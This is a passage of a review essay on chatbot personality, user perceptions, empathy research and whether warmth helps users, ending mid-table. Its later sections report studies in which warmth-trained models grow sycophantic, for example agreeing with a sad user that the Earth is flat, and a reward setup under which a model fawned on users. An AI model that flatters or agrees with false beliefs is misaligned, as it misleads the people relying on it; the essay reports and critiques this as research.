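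Even here, the improvement may not have come from psychology. Kutasov and colleagues believe the psychological content was important, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well. To find out, they would need to train a second model on the same number of equally well-written stories about kind AIs, without the psychological skills and inner monologue. If that model behaved just as well in new situations, developers could do without the psychology. If it behaved worse, that would be the first good evidence that psychological ideas improve a trained character, though it would not show that anyone needs to give the model a personality test.

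## How users respond to a chatbot's personality

A trained character makes an assistant more engaging only if users notice it and respond to it. In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people treat computers as social partners, and two years later Byron Reeves and Nass developed this idea into the Media Equation. *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2020) summarises it as the claim that people unconsciously attribute personalities to machines, as they do to one another. Heppner (2024) adds that personality helps us understand and predict what a social partner will do, and probably does the same with a chatbot.

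Wei, Li and Ding (2025), in *Towards Anthropomorphic Conversational AI Part I*, cite research suggesting that human-like AI improves satisfaction and engagement. In their own experiment, volunteers exchanged over 3,000 rounds of messages with one character, which ran either on a plain language model or on a system built to imitate human thinking in conversation. Separate evaluators, who had not talked to the character, found the second version more socially intelligent, which is a narrower result than improved satisfaction or engagement.

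### Four meanings of "engaging"

When people call an assistant engaging, they may mean that users like it, trust it, spend a long time with it or get more done with it. One of these can be true without the others. For example, someone may trust a curt timetable service and use it for only ten seconds to find the right train.

Researchers usually measure these outcomes separately, but they define them differently. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) measures competence with the statement that a chatbot "is capable", and measures trust on a separate scale. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, counts nearly the same statement towards trust, along with statements about honesty and having the user's best interests at heart. A chatbot that seemed more capable but no more honest would therefore score higher on trust in the second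 study, but might not in the first.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) had people set a chatbot's personality with sliders and also report how much control they felt they had. This is a sensible precaution, since being given a choice may be enough to make people more satisfied.

### The personality users see

In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the personality a chatbot reports with the one its users perceive. They built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o and told each to be extremely high or low on one Big Five trait, using adjectives from Serapio-García and colleagues' list. The chatbots' tasks were interviewing a job candidate, handling problems in public service, giving social support, planning a trip and teaching a topic.

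Each of 500 people talked to one chatbot, rated its personality on a 15-item version of the BFI-2 and filled in a questionnaire about the experience. The chatbots also rated themselves on three personality questionnaires. These self-ratings agreed well with one another, at 0.85 on average, but much less well with the users' ratings.

| Trait | Users' rating of chatbots told to be high (1–5) | Users' rating of chatbots told to be low (1–5) | Correlation between self-report and users' ratings |
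|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| Openness | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.23 |

(The ratings are averages over the five tasks.)

Users could easily tell a kind chatbot from an unkind one, but the other traits were harder to see. Even chatbots instructed to be extremely introverted came across as slightly outgoing, perhaps because a chatbot that has to keep a conversation going cannot be very quiet. In the social support task, users found the chatbots instructed to be extremely unconscientious just as conscientious as the others.

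The correlations probably understate the link a little. Only one person rated each chatbot, with three questions per trait, so the ratings were noisy. Also, for any given trait, four-fifths of the chatbots had instructions about a different one. Still, the self-reports would have given a developer a poor idea of how users saw any trait except agreeableness.

How much users valued the conversation was also more closely related to the personality they perceived than to the one the chatbot reported. In the travel task, ratings of the experience correlated at 0.76 with perceived conscientiousness and 0.71 with perceived agreeableness. The chatbot's self-reported traits did not correlate with experience above 0.17 in any task. Zou and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate a chatbot's personality through real tasks with users rather than questionnaires.

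The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same person rated the personality and the experience in one sitting. Someone who got a good itinerary may have rated everything more highly. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people who read a conversation with an agreeable chatbot judged it more intelligent and more conscientious than a disagreeable one, which suggests that a good impression of one trait can raise ratings of others.

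The links also varied by task. In social support, where a warm personality ought to matter most, the correlation between perceived agreeableness and experience was only 0.17. With at most 100 people per task, that could easily be due to chance.

A proper test of the premise would compare the experiences of people who happened to get an agreeable chatbot with those of people who got a disagreeable one. The chatbots' self-reports are a rough substitute, since models closely follow instructions about personality when they answer questionnaires, but they hardly predicted users' experience. The study therefore gives good evidence that people enjoy talking to chatbots they consider agreeable, but much weaker evidence that making a chatbot agreeable improves their experience.

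### Words people use for assistants

Users may also notice traits that the Big Five leave out. Psychologists derived the Big Five from words that describe people, and Völkel and colleagues did the same for voice assistants. They collected adjectives from an online survey of 135 people, a laboratory study in which 30 people used Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, and 30,000 app reviews. They added Goldberg's adjectives for people, cut the list to 349, and had 744 people rate the assistant they used most.

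Factor analysis produced ten dimensions instead of five. The "serviceable" dimension includes words like "accurate" and "capable", while "artificial" includes "robotic", "fake" and "monotonous". "Dysfunctional" covers "lazy" and "inoperable". Others are closer to human traits, such as "approachable" (gentle, relaxed, respectful) and "social-entertaining" (humorous, playful).

This makes sense, because people use trait words to mark differences. "Artificial" is an obvious way to describe Siri but is rarely useful for describing a person. An assistant is also a product, so its users care first about whether it works. A developer who measured only the Big Five could miss the complaint that an assistant sounds robotic.

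The ten dimensions are not a finished replacement, though. Each rater judged only one of three assistants, so most of the variation must have come from differences between the raters. The dimensions may therefore describe how a happy Alexa user differs from an annoyed one better than they describe how assistants differ. They also explained only 49% of the variation, and 86 of the adjectives did not clearly belong to any dimension.

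Chatbots that run on language models may need yet another set of personality dimensions. In *The Personality Dimensions GPT-3 Expresses During Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2024), Kovačević and three colleagues had 425 people rate 147 descriptors. The results overlapped only partly with human personality models. They also differed from the results for voice assistants, where users had focused more on whether the assistant was useful. If people describe assistants differently as the technology improves, any fixed list of dimensions will quickly become outdated.

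### Matching the assistant to the user

Perhaps no single personality suits everyone, and an assistant's personality should resemble its user's. Nass and Youngme Moon reported in 2000 that people preferred computers with personalities like their own. Völkel and colleagues describe a later study in which people liked and trusted voice assistants more when the assistant's personality matched theirs.

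Evidence from newer chatbots is mixed. In *Assessing the Impact of Chatbot-Human Personality Congruence on User Behavior*, Kuhail, Bahja and colleagues (2024) had 54 college students use three advising chatbots, one extraverted, one agreeable and one conscientious. The students rated their trust, their intention to use each chatbot and how engaged they expected to be. Matching the chatbot's personality to the student's made a difference mainly for extraverted students and had no significant effect for agreeable or conscientious ones. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect, and students' stated intention to use a chatbot may not predict whether they keep using it.

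*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger test that looked at the quality of people's work. Ju and Aral paired 1,258 people with GPT-4o agents and randomly set each of an agent's Big Five traits to high or low. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, rewrite the text and choose or generate images while the person worked on the same screen. The pairs produced 7,266 advertisements, which 1,168 other people rated.

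Three combinations stood out for lowering quality:

| Person | Agent | Estimated effect on quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | −0.39 |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | −0.29 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | −0.26 |

The statistical model behind these figures compares people at opposite ends of a trait, so the difference between two typical users would be much smaller. The results also only partly support matching users with similar agents. Extraverted people wrote better text with extraverted agents, and conscientious people with conscientious ones, but conscientious people also did better with open agents, and open people wrote better text with conscientious agents. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they could not have fully predicted which pairings would work well or badly, so the finding is hard for a developer to use.

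It is also unclear how the personality prompts could have had these effects, since they shifted the agents' language by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on the researchers' own measures. The chat logs show that agents in the three worst pairings challenged their partners slightly less and took direction slightly more, which may partly explain the results. An agent that goes along with a weak idea may be pleasant to work with but produce a worse advertisement.

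Participants answered 35 questions about how well the pair had worked together. None of the 25 combinations of human and agent traits had a significant effect on their answers once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The study may have been too small to detect slight effects, but its results suggest that an agent's personality can change the quality of the work without changing how people rate the teamwork.

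Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to ordinary assistants. Participants did not learn until the end whether their partner was a person or an AI, whereas ChatGPT users know they are talking to an AI. The researchers also ran some of the advertisements on X, but that experiment linked the advertisements' quality to clicks. They multiplied two results to estimate that the worst pairing reduces clicks by about 2.7%, and did not compare the pairings' clicks directly.

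### Human-like design in several countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) made sure people knew they were talking to a chatbot. In their first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for four to five minutes about everyday topics such as food.

When asked directly, 78% of people rated the chatbot as empathetic and 75% as conscious. When people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness and 5.5% mentioned empathy. They more often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%), how fast it replied (23%) and whether it seemed authentic (18%). Rating scales can apparently suggest ideas that people didn't already have, which is a reason to be careful with any questionnaire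 about a chatbot's personality.

The second experiment used these cues to make a chatbot more or less human-like. It involved 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. One change, to the chatbot's style, gave it a human name and icon, casual language, emojis, and replies that varied in length and speed. The other, to its sociability, made it warmer and more empathetic and had it ask follow-up questions and adapt to the user's manner. People talked to a chatbot with both changes, one or neither.

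Each change made the chatbot seem about 0.2 points more human-like on a five-point scale, and together they added 0.39 points. They did not make it seem more intelligent or competent.

The researchers measured trust with a game for real rewards, in which people decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The most and least human-like versions received almost the same amount, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. The researchers also showed statistically that any average effect was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, which is stronger evidence than just failing to find a difference.

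People wrote more to the most human-like chatbot, by 0.25 standard deviations. The paper describes this measure as the number of messages in one place and their average length in another. The chatbot also wrote more, though nobody had told it to, so each may have prompted the other to write more.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that because people saw the chatbot as no more capable and no closer to sharing their goals, they did not trust it more. This is plausible, but to test it they would need to vary the chatbot's competence as well. The result may not hold outside small talk, since someone deciding whether to follow a chatbot's medical advice has more at stake than someone discussing recipes.

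The average effects varied somewhat between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend, and it raised their self-reported trust. In Japan, the version with the human style but without the extra sociability lowered all three. Each version had only about 100 users per country and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory, so they are not a sound basis for designing a Japanese product.

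### Which outcomes changed

| Meaning of "engaging" | Effect of personality or human-like design |
|---|---|
| Liking | Sometimes higher, sometimes lower, depending on the user |
| Trust | No average effect in the trust game; some gains and losses in what particular groups reported |
| Time spent | Unknown, though people wrote more in short chats |
| Task success | Some pairings produced better or worse advertisements |

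Companies care a lot about how much time people spend with a chatbot, so the lack of evidence on this is surprising. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues capped chats in their first experiment at five minutes, Ju and Aral gave every pair 40 minutes, and Zou and colleagues set a short task. To find out whether personality keeps people talking, researchers would have to let participants leave when they like and see whether they come back the next day.

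In the ten-country experiment, 76% of participants said they would prefer an AI more human-like than the one they had just used. They may well enjoy it more, but in the second experiment, making the chatbot more human-like did not increase users' trust on average.

### Whose perceptions count

The case for measuring users' perceptions is still strong. A company that wants a warm assistant needs users to find it warm, regardless of how it scores on a self-report questionnaire. Users can also report qualities that personality questionnaires don't cover, such as an awkward pause before each reply.

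The same assistant makes different impressions on different people. In the ten-country experiment, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated GPT-4o 3.98 out of 5 on average for being human-like, while people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated it 3.29. That gap is larger than the 0.39 points the researchers gained by redesigning the chatbot. However, they grouped the countries after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the gap. People in some countries may also use the top of a rating scale more freely, which would be another case of the measurement invariance problem, this time between groups of people. Ratings also varied with age, rising until roughly the late forties and then falling.

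The personality people perceive in a chatbot therefore depends partly on who is judging it. A company can allow for this by recruiting raters from the people who will use the assistant, collecting several ratings of each version, and having one group judge the personality and another judge the task results.

Users' perceptions are a better guide to some of a chatbot's qualities than to others. If users consistently find an assistant patient, its manner needs little further testing, but if they find it knowledgeable, someone still has to check its answers, especially as people seem to think a chatbot is cleverer when it is nice to them.

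## Whether a chatbot can be empathetic

Most people in the ten-country experiment rated GPT-4o as empathetic, but they may have meant quite different things by the word, as psychologists do. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

### Understanding, feeling and caring

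Cognitive empathy means understanding what another person feels, and affective empathy means feeling something in response. Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, also describe motivational empathy, wishing someone well and being willing to spend time or effort on them. They suggest that cognitive empathy is the easiest kind for a language model because it only requires recognising and acknowledging an emotion. A model might imitate affective empathy, but researchers mostly agree that current models don't have it.

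Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she has failed an exam but is fine. The model might correctly pick "disappointed" from a list of emotions, a typical empathy-test task. It might also write a reply that comforts her, or actually care how she is. Success at one is poor evidence of the others. A con artist can read and comfort people well without caring about them, and a devoted but awkward friend may be bad at reading and comforting people.

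### Scores on empathy tests

*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) gave 11 models a set of standard empathy tests in 2024 and compared the results with published scores for people. The table shows the three best models, which newer models have since overtaken.

| Test and range | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining white lies, bluffs and misunderstandings in stories (0–4) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 (eight-year-olds) |
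| Choosing the emotion that a situation would cause (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 (psychology students) |
| Recognising emotions in pictures of eyes (0–1) | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 (master's students) |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, a self-report (0–64) | 14.0 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 44.5 (psychology students) |

The best models clearly understood written descriptions of emotions about as well as educated adults did. Williams and Rosman conclude that large models have much less affective empathy than people but consistently beat them at cognitive empathy, and the second claim is too strong. On the stories, the models' perfect scores beat only those of primary-school children. Only GPT-4o clearly outscored the psychology students on emotional understanding, by about 0.8 of the students' standard deviation. On the pictures, Claude and Gemini did worse than people, and GPT-4o's lead was not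 statistically significant.

The low affective scores are harder to interpret. The Toronto questionnaire has 16 statements about the respondent's own reactions, each scored from 0 to 4, with half scored in reverse. A model that answered "never" to everything because it has no feelings would get 0 on each of the eight regular statements and 4 on each of the reversed ones, for a total of 32. GPT-4o scored only 14, which, taken literally, means that it often agreed with statements such as "I become irritated when someone cries". Five of the weaker models scored exactly 0, which would require the least empathetic answer to every item. It seems more likely that the researchers counted refusals as zeros, or did not reverse the scores on the reversed items, than that the models gave those answers.

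Even with perfect scoring, the questionnaire would only show whether a model's answers describe it as having feelings. GPT-4's self-ratings on PsychoBench's empathy scale had already been very high. Williams and Rosman themselves warn that self-report scales are a doubtful measure of affective empathy, even in people.

### Replies that people rate as empathetic

Studies of what models write have produced much clearer results. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They rated each reply's compassion on a five-point scale and chose the better one.

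In the first experiment, the human replies came from the best five of ten people who tried the task. The AI replies had an average rating of 4.08 and the human replies 3.50, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. In the third experiment, the human writers were five trained volunteers from a crisis helpline. The AI replies again averaged 4.08, while the volunteers' replies averaged 3.47, no higher than those of the selected amateurs in the first experiment.

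In the fourth experiment, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were. The AI's largest advantage was in caring, at 1.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for understanding. Caring is also the quality the AI is least likely to have, so these ratings must reflect how caring a reply sounds.

Crisis volunteers work by telephone, where tone of voice and patience matter, so a written exercise doesn't test them at their best. The judges also had not been through the experiences they read about. But other studies have found similar results. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI, by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The chatbot also did better in 13 of the 15 health care studies reviewed in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*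 (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025).

Gueorguieva and colleagues think models do well because they have learned a formula that people like. They listed ten things that supportive writers do, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling, giving advice and sharing a similar experience, and marked where each appeared in 593 replies to people seeking support on Reddit. A typical AI reply paraphrases the problem and validates the feeling, perhaps several times, then gives advice and information. This pattern appeared in about 90% of the AI replies and 61% of the human ones. A longer version matched 83% to 90% of the AI replies and accounted for most of the text in them. The researchers had designed the pattern around these replies, so a good match was expected, but it also fitted 60% to 83% of the replies from three newer models.

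In the first sample, the models never shared an experience of their own, while 17% of the replies by paid human writers did. In the second sample, 68% of popular Reddit comments did. Models also rarely asked questions. In an earlier comparison by Welivita and Pu, described in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), GPT-4's replies scored about 31% higher than people's but relied on flattery, emojis and generic reassurance.

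Mark Thornton offers a different explanation in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026). A model learns from millions of attempts to comfort people, and its reply resembles an average of them. Averages of many people's guesses tend to be better than most individual guesses because the errors cancel out, and Thornton argues that something similar happens with comforting words. This may be part of the answer, but developers also train assistants to write replies that people rate highly, so good ratings should be expected.

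### The same reply under a different label

These studies compare different texts, but Rubin and colleagues kept the text the same and changed what people believed about its source. Their *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 participants. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply, which they believed came from either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote all the replies, but people who thought a person had written theirs rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathetic.

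Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated this experiment for a university course, using a newer model and analysing data from 272 participants. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations, and it was clear for feeling and caring but not statistically significant for understanding. Rubin and colleagues similarly found that the label mattered most when replies emphasised shared emotion and care. This makes sense, since people can more easily believe that a machine has understood them than that it is sorry for them. But the penalty was modest, and in Zhao's data the replies labelled as AI still averaged more than 8 out of 10.

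An openly labelled AI still beats a person only if its better wording outweighs the penalty for being known to be an AI. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiment with crisis volunteers, labelling the responses cut the AI's lead from 0.83 points to 0.38, and the share of choices in its favour from 74% to 62%. They also describe an earlier study in which people who knew the true source felt equally heard by AI and by humans. Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy* reports that the penalty in that study was smaller among people with a positive view of AI.

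### Live and longer conversations

Most of this research uses a single written reply, but Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested live conversations in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, told them which, and let them exchange messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners were other participants, with the same instructions to be supportive. The main analysis covered 944 people.

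Among people who had chosen AI, those who got an AI partner rated it 0.72 points more empathetic than those who got a human rated theirs. Among people who had chosen a human, AI partners were not rated significantly more empathetic than human ones. Another model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to come from how people received them.

The title suggests that having a choice makes AI support better, but the researchers did not randomise who got a choice. People who choose AI may like AI more to begin with. The data fit that explanation quite well, because getting the partner they had chosen made no difference to people who talked to a human. Most participants preferred AI (70% in one experiment and 63% in the other), and for them the usual finding held in a live conversation, at least when the AI was compared with an untrained stranger.

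Five minutes is still short, and a formula that works once may become less effective when repeated. *EmoHarbor* (2026) tested models in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. One model, Doubao-Pro, became noticeably more repetitive as conversations went on, and simulated users often left early because the support wasn't helping. Real users might be more or less patient than simulated ones.

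*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) followed real people who used non-empathetic, standard and empathetic versions of a chatbot that coached them to exercise. Some participants rated the non-empathetic version as the most empathetic, although the researchers thought the difference was obvious and an AI rater agreed with them. The study reports that users still benefited from more empathetic coaching. If so, users' ratings of a chatbot's empathy may be a poor guide to whether that empathy helps them.

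### Training a model on a theory of empathy

Developers who want more empathetic replies need a way to score them during training. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring on the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's 1981 "empathy cycle", which describes empathy as a process between two people. The supporter understands what the other person is going through and expresses that understanding, and the other person then perceives it. If the last step fails, the person does not feel understood, however well the supporter understood them.

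For each training example, the model reads a message from an invented user, then writes an analysis of the user's feelings, followed by a reply. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judges the results from several viewpoints.

| Score | Viewpoint | Text judged | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonation | Supporter | The analysis | Identifying the feelings, their causes and the user's unspoken needs |
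| Expression | Supporter | The reply | Conveying that understanding in a warm and natural way |
| Reception | Person seeking support | The reply | Probably leaving the user feeling understood and comforted |
| Bystander | Onlooker | The reply | Being clear and accurate, without repetition or flattery |

The judge gives each score on a five-point scale, which the researchers convert to a range from 0 to 1. They combine the first three with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is low, and then subtract a penalty for poor bystander scores:

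empathy = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

reward = empathy − 0.5 × (1 − bystander)

Here are two invented replies with the same ordinary average for the first three scores:

| | Polished but unhelpful reply | Plainer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Resonation | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Expression | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reception | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Empathy (harmonic mean) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bystander | 0.6 | 0.8 |
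| Reward | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The model produces several replies to the same message, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A small penalty discourages very long replies.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples, and its score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence in difficult social situations, rose from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. Training it instead with a general-purpose reward model, not based on a theory of empathy, raised the score to 62.3. Training it to imitate human-written replies lowered the score to 38.2, perhaps because the replies varied so much in quality. Their method helped a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, less, raising its score from 83.1 to 85.7.

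An AI judge also scores EQ-Bench3, so the model may partly have learned to produce what AI judges score highly. To check, the researchers asked 68 people to compare replies without knowing which model had written them. For empathy, people preferred the trained model to the original in 62.5% of comparisons on everyday dialogues and 68.8% on EQ-Bench3 scenarios. They preferred it to the model trained with the general reward in 66.7% of comparisons on EQ-Bench3 scenarios, but in only half on everyday dialogues. These raters were also onlookers, and the "seeker" in the training was a language model's prediction of how a user would feel, so no real person seeking support took part.

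When the researchers removed one score at a time, removing resonation lowered the EQ-Bench3 result the most, to 62.3. Removing the bystander score lowered it to 64.9 but made the replies warmer. With little or no bystander penalty, the model began to fawn on users instead of helping with their problems.

A model rewarded for finding hidden feelings may keep bringing up sadness that a person hasn't mentioned, and that person may not feel understood. In one of the paper's examples, a mother writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The original model calls this wonderful, while the trained one calls the moment "bittersweet" and tells her that she deserves this peace. Wang and colleagues see this as deeper understanding because the scenario describes such moments as rare, which implies that she is tired. She might be, but she might also just be enjoying the quiet.

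*From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) tries to reduce such mistakes by giving the judge information about the particular user, drawn from a long history of conversations. It reports further improvement but, like the original work, trains on one reply at a time.

PERM is good evidence for the weak version of the argument for psychological analysis. Its developers used a psychological theory to decide what to reward, and people often preferred the resulting model. Like the earlier systems based on theories of counselling and emotion, PERM doesn't need to assume that the model has traits, because the judge scores only what the model writes.

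The PERM results give less support to the claim that developers need psychology. The general reward model produced about a third of the improvement without using any psychological theory. The bystander score, which the researchers added themselves, mattered more than two of the three scores taken from Barrett-Lennard. Someone with no training in psychology might also have thought of rewarding replies that show understanding, sound kind and leave the user feeling better. Nobody has compared PERM with a scoring guide written by such a person.

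Training a chatbot to write more empathetic replies won't necessarily make it seem more human. Kleinberg and colleagues found that models can write text that seems empathetic but not human, or human but not empathetic.

### Empathy without feeling or cost

Gueorguieva and colleagues cite Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2022) and Anat Perry (2023) for the objection that AI has no emotions, and so cannot truly empathise if empathy means sharing another person's feelings or wanting to relieve their distress. Better wording cannot answer this objection, because it concerns whether the chatbot has emotions.

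One reply is that this standard is too strict. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which an AI system could plausibly do. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the word "empathy" means. The word matters in practice because someone who hears that a chatbot is empathetic may reasonably think the chatbot cares.

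One objection to calling chatbots empathetic is that they give up nothing to listen, and this applies however empathy is defined. When a friend stays up late to listen, they give up time and energy, which shows that you matter to them. A chatbot would give the same attention to anyone at any hour, so its attention doesn't show that you matter to it. The friend's effort also strengthens a relationship that you can rely on later. The Association for Psychological Science describes a distinction that Molly Crockett and others make between this "thick" empathy and the "thin" kind that a chatbot offers.

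The experiments with labels give this objection some support. If only the words mattered, people would value the same reply equally whoever sent it. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, adds that people still tend to prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. One of AI empathy's best-known critics and one of its main defenders co-wrote the review, so the two sides evidently agree on much of the evidence but disagree about how much it matters.

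Michael Inzlicht and his colleagues defend empathetic chatbots, arguing that empathy takes place between two parties, so the person receiving it can benefit whether or not the other party feels anything. On this view, the benefit comes from feeling heard, which a chatbot can provide. Human empathy is also scarce, because listening is tiring and professionals burn out. In the study that Neuroscience News reports on, AI replies were associated with more hope and less distress.

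Talking to a chatbot instead of a person can even be an advantage. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study expected a human to be more emotionally supportive than an AI but also more judgemental, and most chose the AI. Perry's critics could say that a chatbot gives up nothing to listen, but it also doesn't ask for anything in return. However, the human in Shi and colleagues' study was a stranger, and people might have chosen differently if they could have talked to a friend.

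Thornton doubts that benefits to users are enough to justify AI empathy. He compares it to a placebo, which can make patients feel better and still be wrong to prescribe. The comparison is strongest when users think that a person is writing to them, or that the chatbot really feels for them. It is weaker when they know what they are talking to, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues' results suggest that much of the appeal remains when responses are labeled as AI-written.

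Perry also worries about messages between people. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, she says that if everyone suspects a kind message came from a machine, its perceived sincerity may disappear. Rubin and colleagues found signs of this. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathetic. Zhao's smaller replication found no significant effect of this kind.

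The objection succeeds against the claim that a chatbot cares about its users, which none of these studies supports. But a chatbot's replies could still comfort people, and there is reasonable evidence that they do. Developers can try to provide that comfort without encouraging users to believe the chatbot cares, though PERM's scoring guide partly works against this by rewarding replies that sound human and have the tone of a caring friend. A developer could keep rewarding understanding but penalize the model for claiming to share the user's feelings or to have been through something similar.

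## Whether warmth and engagement serve the user

The fourth premise of the argument for psychological analysis is that users benefit from a more human-like and engaging assistant. Some critics accept that developers can build such an assistant but doubt that they should want to. A user can receive comforting replies from a chatbot for a month and be no better off.

### The case against the goal

Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this objection in *Mirages*. They argued against making dialogue systems more human-like than necessary, because people who treat a system as a person may misjudge what it is and rely on it too much.

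Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, raises concerns in his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) about "seemingly conscious AI", systems that imitate consciousness well enough to convince people. In a shorter commentary in The Japan Times, *The conscious AI is coming* (2025), he calls the question of whether AI is really conscious a distraction, since the illusion alone could lead people to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. In a passage of the essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he asks developers to maximise usefulness "while minimizing markers of consciousness". He argues that an assistant should not claim to feel shame or jealousy, or say that it suffers.

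Training on people's judgements, which mostly come from short conversations, makes the objection harder to answer. People tend to like comfort and agreement, so this training can produce an assistant that flatters them when they are wrong and makes them want to come back whether or not it helps. Users can't easily correct this through their ratings, because they rate the harmful replies highly. If that is right, a better understanding of what makes a chatbot engaging could make the problem worse.

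### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier manner makes a model less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the new replies: GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 32B, Mistral Small and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

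| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common false beliefs | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After allowing for differences between models and tests, the researchers estimated that error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Their abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than this average.

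The warm models fell further behind the original models when users were sad or mistaken. The gap grew to 11.9 points when a question came with a sentence expressing sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models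 on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Compared with the originals, these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint, tested one kind of warmth. Its instructions told GPT-4o to rewrite messages "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", validating feelings and offering reassurance, but included no examples of a friend who kindly disagrees. A good nurse can be warm while telling a patient something unwelcome. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that other ways of making a model warm might not reduce its reliability in the same way, and suggest training on the replies of skilled therapists.

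### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the retraining itself. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and used it to train three models with about 8 billion parameters each. One version of each model learned from warm replies, another from the original replies, and a third from replies whose tone depended on the subject. Ibrahim and colleagues had not made the comparison with the original replies. The table averages the three models' scores.

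| Test | Before training | Tone unchanged | Warm | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |

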